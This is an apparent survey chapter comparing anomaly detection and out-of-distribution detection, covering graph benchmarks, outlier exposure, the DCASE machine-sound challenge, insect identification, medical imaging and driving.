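The most balanced test of each field's methods on the other's problem uses graphs, which are sets of points joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. *Unifying Unsupervised Graph-Level Anomaly Detection and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced UB-GOLD, a benchmark with 18 methods and 35 datasets. The datasets cover four scenarios, two from each field.

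| Scenario | Datasets | Graphs to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Natural anomalies | 4 | molecules with unexpected biological activity |
| One class as the anomaly | 11 | graphs from a class left out of training |
| Shift between datasets | 10 | graphs from another dataset of the same kind |
| Shift within a dataset | 10 | molecules of a different size, core structure or protein target |

Six of the methods were designed for anomaly detection and four for OOD detection. The other eight turn each graph into a list of features and apply an isolation forest or a one-class SVM. All the methods train only on ordinary graphs. The table shows the four methods with the best average rank and the other three OOD methods.

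| Method | Designed for | Mean AUROC | Mean rank out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGNET | anomalies | 75.86 | 3.37 |
| CVTGAD | anomalies | 71.07 | 3.69 |
| GOOD-D | OOD inputs | 71.05 | 4.14 |
| OCGTL | anomalies | 73.14 | 5.43 |
| GOODAT | OOD inputs | 61.91 | 9.43 |
| AAGOD | OOD inputs | 61.54 | 9.89 |
| GraphDE | OOD inputs | 60.38 | 10.58 |

Of the 35 datasets, 20 are OOD tests, so the anomaly detection methods SIGNET and CVTGAD had to do well on OOD detection to rank so high. GOOD-D, an OOD detection method, also did well on anomalies and nearly tied with CVTGAD on mean AUROC. Whether a method was labelled as OOD or anomaly detection was therefore a poor guide to where it would work. No method was best on more than 12 datasets. On a dataset where the OOD molecules differ in size, GOOD-D scored 68.4% and SIGNET 57.3%.

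Methods transfer between the fields more easily in UB-GOLD than in *OpenOOD*, probably because UB-GOLD removes the main difference between the fields. Its detectors don't rely on labelled classes, and they don't have to classify the ordinary graphs or locate a small defect. The second scenario also builds its anomalies from class labels, so it closely resembles an OOD test. Only the first scenario has anomalies that weren't made by splitting a dataset, and it is small. One of its four datasets has just ten anomalous molecules in the test, so SIGNET's seven-point deficit there is weak evidence.

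The scores are also optimistic, because Wang and colleagues chose each method's settings by its performance on the test data to estimate the best result it could reach. The ranking might change if users had to choose the settings without seeing any anomalies.

The two groups of methods also shared some weaknesses. Most detected far-OOD graphs better than near-OOD ones, and most got worse when Wang and colleagues made 10% to 30% of the training graphs anomalous or OOD. When the graphs differed mainly in size, the anomaly detectors did much worse than the simpler two-step methods.

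### Training with outliers

Outlier exposure, a training technique that both fields use, involves collecting a large set of images that are probably not ID and training a classifier to be unsure about them. The 2018 paper that named the technique has "anomaly detection" in its title, but most of its experiments are OOD tests with classifiers.

For a classifier f with k classes, Hendrycks and colleagues minimize

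E_in[−log f_y(x)] + λ · E_out[−(1/k) · Σ_c log f_c(x′)].

The first term is the usual classification loss for an ID image x with label y. The second applies to the auxiliary outliers x′ and is smallest when the model gives all k classes the same probability. The constant λ balances the two terms. Hendrycks and colleagues used separate validation data to set it to 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

In the size sorter example, the glove had probabilities of about 0.98 for "medium" and 0.01 for each of the other sizes, so MSP accepted it. If the glove is one of the auxiliary outliers, its second term is 3.02. The minimum is 1.10, reached when each size has a probability of one third. Training lowers the term towards that minimum, so the glove's highest probability falls from 0.98 towards 0.33, and MSP can then detect it.

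The benefit of training on photographs of gloves depends on whether the sorter also learns to detect other foreign objects. It might detect a rag, but photographs of gloves and rags may not teach it to detect a washer's missing thread. Outlier exposure is therefore another way of guessing p_out, the distribution of the OOD inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the auxiliary images separate from the test set and assumed that what the network learned from a very varied collection would carry over to the test images.

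It did in their tests. The table compares MSP before and after outlier exposure. FPR95 here is the false alarm rate on ID images, as Hendrycks and colleagues define it.

| Classifier trained on | Auxiliary outliers | AUROC, before / after | FPR95, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 89.3 / 97.8 | 34.9 / 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 73.1 / 87.9 | 62.7 / 38.5 |
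| Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-22K | 64.9 / 92.2 | 66.3 / 14.0 |
| Places365 | ImageNet-22K | 66.5 / 90.6 | 63.5 / 28.2 |

It also worked for text. Using sentences from Wikipedia as outliers raised the AUROC of a film-review classifier from 61.6% to 89.3%. A house-number classifier trained with ordinary photographs as outliers could detect emojis, which look quite different from both. But when Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as outliers, the classifier quickly memorized the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else.

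### A plain classifier as an anomaly detector

Anomaly detection researchers long had a good reason not to train an ordinary classifier to separate normal data from outliers, which is that it could accept outliers unlike those in training. Suppose sound nuts have tints near 0 and the only outliers in training have tints near 5. A simple classifier might put its boundary at 2.5 and accept everything below it, including a nut with a tint of −8. A one-class method that learns a compact region around 0 would reject that nut.

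Ruff and colleagues tested whether this matters for photographs. Their one-class method, the hypersphere classifier, turns an image x into features φ(x) and has a separate loss for each kind of training image:

- ‖φ(x)‖² for a normal image;
- −log(1 − e^(−‖φ(x)‖²)) for an outlier.

The first loss term pulls normal images towards the centre. The second pushes outliers away, since it is about 1.5 for an outlier at a distance of 0.5 and only 0.02 at a distance of 2. The plain classifier used the same images but had no centre.

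The next table gives the average AUROC with each CIFAR-10 class treated as normal in turn. GT+ is an older method that learns to recognise how an image has been transformed.

| Method | Random outliers in training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GT+ | no | 90.1 |
| GT+ | yes | 95.6 |
| Hypersphere classifier | yes | 95.9 |
| Plain classifier | yes | 96.1 |

The plain classifier was at least as good as the specialized methods. With only 128 random images as outliers, it was competitive with the best methods that used no outliers. On ImageNet, it scored 97.7%, slightly above the hypersphere classifier's 97.3%. An earlier paper had reported only 56.1% for a similar classifier on the same test. Ruff and colleagues suspect, but are not certain, that the gap arose because the earlier training batches did not balance normal images and outliers.

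They think a few photographs are so informative because each contains details at many scales, from fine textures to whole shapes. To test this, they trained with 64 outlier images and blurred them by increasing amounts. Even slight blurring made detection much worse, and with enough blurring the hypersphere classifier outperformed the plain one. This fits their explanation, though blurring also makes the outliers look less like the sharp photographs in the test. On handwritten digits, which have far less detail, the hypersphere classifier was better with or without blurring, as the tint example suggests.

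Liznerski and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 against newer competitors. This time the plain classifier needed 256 random images, rather than 64, to beat the best competitor on ImageNet. A single well-chosen outlier was enough to reach 79.3%. One-class training still did better with fewer than 32 outliers or with outliers that were not very informative.

### Where outlier exposure fails

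In some of the same experiments, random photographs helped much less. When all classes but one were normal, the methods needed more outliers. On MVTec AD, random photographs were not very informative. A picture of a beach differs from one of a metal nut in almost every respect, so a network can learn to separate the two without learning to detect scratches.

Developers of industrial anomaly detectors often create outliers for training by adding artificial defects to normal photographs, as CutPaste does. Both fields use the same training technique, but the outliers have to resemble what the user wants to detect.

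Outlier exposure can also do harm when the auxiliary outliers include classes the classifier should recognise. In *OpenOOD*, it scored 63.7% on CIFAR-100's near-OOD images, well below MSP's 80.1%, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 51.4%. The auxiliary images were the whole TinyImageNet training set, which includes some of CIFAR-100's own classes. *OpenOOD* removed 2,502 of TinyImageNet's 10,000 test images because of this overlap. If the training set has a similar overlap, about a quarter of the "outliers" trained the classifier to be unsure about objects it should have recognised. UDG, which tries to filter out such images, kept an accuracy of 77.2%.

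Clean outliers can cause problems too. Li and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outlier exposure. The second was better at detecting most kinds of new class, though not handwritten digits. But it was less accurate on ID images, and its accuracy on images with a covariate shift was more than 10% lower. They attribute this to outlier exposure, which trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on a very wide range of images.

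Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ to keep the effect on accuracy negligible for ordinary ID images, which doesn't guarantee that the effect stays negligible when the images change. For the size sorter, outlier exposure might make the alarm for gloves more reliable but cause more wrong sizes whenever someone replaces the lamp. Anyone using it should therefore measure accuracy under the expected changes as well as on the original test set.

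### More recent cross-tests

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) applied a very different kind of anomaly detector to OOD detection. They designed it to detect when a network reaches its answer in an abnormal way, for example because of a hidden trigger. The method makes small random changes to the network's weights and records how the output for each image changes. An image is suspicious if its output doesn't rise and fall together with the outputs for trusted images.

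For the OOD test, the modified score follows all the class probabilities instead of only the predicted class. One version scores each image separately, while the other compares all the test images at once. The table gives AUROC in percent on the OpenOOD benchmarks.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far |
|---|---|---|
| Each image separately | 86.5 / 90.4 | 79.7 / 81.1 |
| All test images together | 85.2 / 93.9 | 76.9 / 86.2 |
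| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 |

The first version came close to the standard methods but did not beat the best of them. The second did best on far-OOD images but trailed on near-OOD ones, much like DRÆM on CIFAR-100. It also has an advantage over the standard scores, because many test images from one unfamiliar source can help it detect one another. Like the batch tests, it doesn't suit the size sorter, which has to judge each nut as it arrives. Both versions are slow, with 2,000 rounds of weight updates in this test.

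In the lunar-lander benchmark, which tests OOD detectors on injected anomalies, Mittag and colleagues found that the best detector depended on the fault. Corrupted observations were easy to detect. A density score for the lander's states was best at detecting a stuck actuator, a control that no longer responds, probably because the lander then drifts into unusual positions. Density had failed on the stuck tint sensor because that sensor kept reporting the most ordinary value. For changes in the simulated physics, a detector called PEDM was strongest, but with a trade-off in how quickly it raised the alarm.

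Reviews of language models also treat the two tasks together. *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xu and Ding, 2024) sorts methods by the role the language model plays instead of by task. This is a reasonable way to organize the literature, but only testing a model on both tasks could show whether it is equally good at them.

### Which parts transfer

Distance-based methods transfer most easily. PatchCore and the nearest-neighbour OOD score both measure how far an input is from stored ordinary examples, and each was among the strongest methods in its half of the *OpenOOD* table. However, PatchCore compares features of small patches, while the OOD score compares features of whole images.

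Pretrained features also transfer between the two problems, as long as they capture the difference the detector has to find. CLIP's features can separate cats from dogs in either field. But if the features don't capture a scratch, no distance computed from them can detect it.

Out-of-distribution scores that depend on class labels can't be used in a defect detector with only one kind of normal product, because there are no classes to tell apart. It is also hard to give a classifier an anomaly detector's sensitivity to small defects, because training on class labels tends to remove that sensitivity. For example, a classifier that sorts nuts by size learns to give scratched and unscratched nuts of the same size the same label, so training encourages it to ignore scratches.

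## What use in factories, clinics and field surveys shows

When factories monitor machines for faults by sound, a change in a machine's speed shows how the two problems differ. Suppose a detector has been trained on the sound of a fan at its usual speed, and an operator then speeds the fan up. The sound changes although nothing has broken. An OOD detector should report the change because the recordings now come from a different distribution. A fault detector should ignore it but still detect a worn bearing at the new speed.

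Chen, Bondi and Das (2022) state in *Learning to Adapt to Domain Shifts with Few-shot Samples in Anomalous Sound Detection* that a new load or new background noise should not trigger a fault alarm. Reporting the change can still be useful. If nobody has recorded a fan at its new speed, the fault detector's scores may mean little, and an engineer should know that before relying on them. The right response is to make new recordings rather than repair the fan.

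### How the DCASE challenge tests for this

DCASE (Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events) is a yearly research challenge, and one of its tasks is to detect faulty machines by their sound. Nishida, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2*, list the changes a system may have to tolerate, including changes in speed, load, temperature, microphone position and background noise. For each machine, teams receive 990 normal recordings from the original condition, only 10 from a new condition, and no recordings of faults. The test mixes normal and faulty recordings from both conditions without labelling the condition, and the system has to use one threshold for both.

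The scoring rule penalizes detectors that confuse a new condition with a fault. Suppose a detector gives these scores:

| Recording | Score |
|---|---|
| Normal, original speed | 1 |
| Faulty, original speed | 2 |
| Normal, new speed | 3 |
| Faulty, new speed | 4 |

At either speed alone, the detector ranks every faulty recording above every normal one, so its AUROC would be 1. DCASE instead compares the normal recordings at each speed with the faulty recordings from both speeds. The AUROC is still 1 for the original speed but only 0.5 for the new one, because normal recordings at the new speed score higher than half of the faulty ones. With a threshold of 2.5, the detector would separate the two speeds perfectly, but it would flag half of the faulty recordings and half of the normal ones, which is no better than chance.

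The official score is the harmonic mean of these AUROCs and a partial AUROC that covers only false positive rates up to 10%. A harmonic mean gives extra weight to low values. The harmonic mean of the two AUROCs in the example is 0.67, while their ordinary average is 0.75.

*Description and Discussion on DCASE 2025 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the organisers' baseline, an autoencoder that scores a recording by its reconstruction error. For a fan, the baseline's AUROC was 71.0% in the original condition and 38.8% in the new one, so normal recordings from the new condition usually had higher errors than faulty ones. For a valve, however, the AUROC rose from 63.5% to 67.2%.

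### How systems adapt

A second version of the baseline uses the ten recordings from the new condition to learn how large reconstruction errors normally are there. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 at the original speed and 3 at the new one. An error of 3 then has a squared distance of 9 using the original speed's standard deviation and 1 using the new speed's, and the detector takes the smaller distance as its score. This lowers the scores of normal recordings at the new speed, but it also lowers the score of a faulty recording at the original speed with the same error.

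In the 2026 development data, this version raised the AUROC for a toy car in the new condition from 37.9% to 53.2%. But on the five machines in that year's final test, it scored 54.8 overall, while the simpler version scored 59.8. In 2025, this version scored higher than the simpler one.

Chen and colleagues adapted a detector to a new condition with only three normal recordings from it. They trained a network to classify recordings by details such as the machine's model and load, so that each class has a centre in the network's feature space. They used the average of the three new recordings as the centre for the new condition. The anomaly score is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The method improved on two baselines by about 10% and matched the best published model on the 2021 DCASE data.

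Unlike most of the anomaly detectors described earlier, this one uses class labels, but they describe the machine and its normal operating conditions, not its faults. Its score also shares a weakness with maximum softmax probability. If a strange sound is farther from every centre by the same amount, the probabilities don't change, just as they didn't for the glove.

A team from Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories (MERL) won in 2026. That year's recordings had two channels, one from a microphone close to the machine and one from a microphone farther away, which picks up relatively more background noise. *The MERL Systems for DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (Fujimura, Wichern and colleagues, 2026) describes three main steps.

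1. A network uses the far microphone to remove the effect of noise from the features of the near one. The team trained it on simulated mixtures of other sounds and noises. With one pretrained audio model, this raised the score for a valve from 66.6 to 93.3, but the score for a bearing stayed at about 62.
2. The detector compares each frequency band with stored normal recordings separately, then averages the distances. A familiar machine sound and a familiar noise therefore don't look suspicious merely because they have never occurred together. The price may be that it misses faults that show up only as an odd combination of ordinary frequencies.
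3. The detector adjusts each distance for how closely packed the stored recordings are nearby, much as the local outlier factor does. Ten recordings usually lie farther apart than 990, so without this step a normal recording from the new condition would tend to score too high.

In one of its four systems, the team replaced the third step with artificial examples, interpolating between the features of the ten recordings until the new condition had 20% as many examples as the original one. All these techniques use information about the shift to correct the fault score, whereas an OOD detector would flag the shift itself.

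### What recent editions scored

The table gives official scores from DCASE (2025) and DCASE (2026).

| System | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best baseline | 56.5 | 59.8 |
| Second-best team | 61.6 | 65.5 |
| Winning team | 61.6 | 70.2 |

The two editions used different machines, and only the later one had a second microphone, so the rise of almost nine points doesn't measure progress directly. The winner's lead over the baseline doubled from about 5 points to 10. But the second-best team in 2026 was less than 6 points ahead of the baseline, so most of the increase came from one team.

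The 2025 results also show that it is hard to ignore a shift without losing sensitivity to faults. Of 35 teams, 25 beat the baselines in the new condition and six beat them in the original condition, but only four did both. Nishida and colleagues found that, among the top 20 teams, a higher AUROC in one condition tended to go with a lower AUROC in the other.

Teams also can't easily tell in advance which system will work, because the final test uses types of machine that are absent from the development data. MERL's winning system scored 64.6 on the development data and 70.2 in the final test. Another MERL system scored higher on the development data, at 66.2, but only 66.0 in the final test.

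A good ranking doesn't guarantee a usable alarm. The official score doesn't depend on the threshold, and two of the 2026 teams that beat the baseline set theirs so low that they flagged every recording. Another, with a score of 61.0, caught no more than 20% of the faults in any machine. The winning system caught every fault in a blower but also flagged 65% of its normal recordings. For a toy drone, it caught 47% of the faults and flagged roughly 17% of the normal recordings. At that rate, a factory microphone making continuous ten-second recordings would trigger nearly 1,500 false alarms a day. An engineer could require several alarms in a row, but the challenge doesn't test such rules.

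These results come from machines that the organisers recorded in a laboratory, not in a working factory. In 2026, they played noise from factories and suburbs through loudspeakers, and for five of the seven development machines they simulated the mixture of machine sound and noise on a computer. Chen and colleagues note that the faults in the 2021 data came from deliberate damage.

### New lamps and new cameras

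Visual inspection has the same conflict, as in the example of the nut under the new lamp. SuperADD prepares for new lighting by varying the brightness of its training photographs, which works when designers can foresee a change and imitate it. If they don't know in advance how a replacement camera will alter colours or sharpness, the DCASE approach is more suitable. Someone photographs a few defect-free parts with the new camera, and the detector adapts to them.

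In both cases, a person has to confirm that the new examples are normal. A detector that adapted automatically to whatever arrived could learn to accept a fault that developed slowly. If a cutting tool wears down over several weeks, the photographs gradually become less like the old ones, as they might when a lamp ages. The photographs alone may not show which has happened. The ten recordings in DCASE are useful because the organisers guarantee that the machine was working normally.

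### Counting insects in streams

Biologists assess the health of a stream partly by counting the insects and other small animals that live in it. They collect specimens with a net, photograph them in a laboratory and identify them. Dietterich worked on BugID, a project that automated the identification. Its classifier recognised 54 classes of interest to the US Environmental Protection Agency with about 90% accuracy.

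However, the United States has some 1,200 species of freshwater insects, and the nets also bring up small rocks, leaves and rubbish. The classifier would give anything it was not trained on one of its 54 names. In 2011, a simple estimate put the equal error rate for detecting new classes at 20%, meaning that at the threshold where the two error rates match, the system would wrongly reject 20% of known specimens and wrongly accept 20% of new ones. Dietterich concluded that the classifier was not usable until someone solved the new-class problem.

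A calculation shows why 90% accuracy was not enough. Suppose 200 of 1,000 specimens belong to new classes, and the classifier is equally accurate on the known specimens the detector accepts and those it rejects.

| | Classifier alone | With the 2011 detector |
|---|---|---|
| Specimens named | 1,000 | 680 |
| Correct names | 720 | 576 |
| Wrong names | 280 | 104 |
| Wrong share of names | 28% | 15% |
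| Specimens left for an expert | 0 | 320 |

The detector roughly halves the share of wrong names, but an expert then has to examine almost a third of the specimens, and half of those belong to classes the classifier was trained on. The result also depends on the share of specimens that belong to new classes. If that share were half, 28% of the names would be wrong even with the detector.

The system should flag specimens that belong to none of the 54 known classes, whether they are rare or common in the sample. A known class may turn up only once in thousands of specimens, and the system should still name it, because a survey that discards rare species misrepresents the stream. A species outside the 54 may be the most common animal in the net, so its photographs would form a dense group in the sample. A detector that looked for sparse regions of the sample could flag the rare known insect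 and accept the common new one. Dietterich's lecture likewise lists a lack of training data near an input and a class missing from the training data as separate reasons to distrust a classifier.

The project needed OOD detection to find new classes, with no differences between cameras or collections to help the detector. Modern networks would probably improve on the 2011 figure, but close relatives of known classes remain difficult to detect, as the high error rates in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* showed.

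Biologists may also want to sort the rejected specimens into species, but a detector's features may not help with that. Dietterich shows a plot of the features of a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Many images of the other four classes lay away from the six known classes, so distance to the known classes helped to reject them. The distances among these new images did not help to separate them into classes, because training had not required the network to tell them apart.

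### Finding disease and refusing a scan

Medicine needs both kinds of detector, sometimes for the same image. Suppose a hospital has one system that looks for signs of disease in chest X-rays and another that checks whether an image is suitable for the first. They should respond differently to these images:

| Image | Disease detector should | Suitability check should |
|---|---|---|
| Chest with a tumour | raise an alarm | accept it |
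| Healthy chest with unusual but harmless anatomy | raise no alarm | accept it |
| Knee | give no result | refuse it |
| Healthy chest from an unfamiliar machine | raise no alarm | refuse it unless someone has tested the system on that machine |

The disease detector does anomaly detection, and the suitability check does OOD detection. Using one score for both could do harm. The suitability check would exclude the patients who most need a result if it reacted to tumours, and a disease detector that reacted to the machine would label healthy people as ill.

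Suppose the disease scores of healthy chests follow a standard normal distribution, and the hospital sets the threshold at 1.645 to keep false alarms at 5%. If a new machine adds 1 to every score, false alarms rise to 26%. As with the new lamp, the AUROC on images from the new machine alone wouldn't show the problem.

To catch an image of the wrong body part, such as a knee, the hospital has to check each image, as with the glove among the nuts, but it can detect an unfamiliar machine by testing a batch. The average score of 25 healthy chests normally varies by only about 0.2, so a rise of 1 is easy to notice. But the hospital doesn't know which patients are healthy, and a wave of pneumonia could raise the average too. A person would still have to find out whether the machine or the patients had changed.

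Rare diseases make the choice harder because, as the studies of long-tailed data showed, researchers disagree about whether to count them as in-distribution. A hospital can settle the matter by deciding what should happen to the image. The check should accept it if the classifier has proved accurate on that disease, and otherwise send it to a doctor, even though it shows the right body part and comes from a familiar machine.

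### Evidence from live use

Driving combines several of these problems. In their review of 3D applications, Li and colleagues give the example of a kangaroo, which a system trained on city streets may never have seen. A car should detect both a kangaroo and a change in the weather, but respond to them differently. It has to avoid the kangaroo at once, even if it can't identify the animal. Stopping for every change in the weather would make the car impractical, and in light rain it may be able to carry on if its other functions still work.

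The driving datasets in the review contain recorded or synthetic scenes. Researchers can use them to compare detectors on identical inputs, but not to find out how often an alarm would interrupt a journey or whether the car or its driver would respond in time.

Published alarm rates and outcomes are scarce for detectors in live use, in fraud detection and model monitoring as well as in driving. Commercial secrecy is probably part of the reason, since a bank has little to gain from telling criminals how many frauds it misses. Live results are also harder to measure than benchmark results, because every input in a benchmark already has a label. A bank investigates the payments its detector flags, so it can count the false alarms, but it learns about a missed fraud only if a customer complains or someone checks a random sample of the other payments.

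The astronomy project SNAD comes closer to real use. It reported the share of its outliers that turned out to be spurious. Although this figure comes from archived observations, it measures how much of an expert's time goes on things nobody was looking for, which AUROC doesn't. Factories and hospitals could publish the same figure for their own alarms, along with the faults and diseases they later found among the inputs their detectors had accepted.
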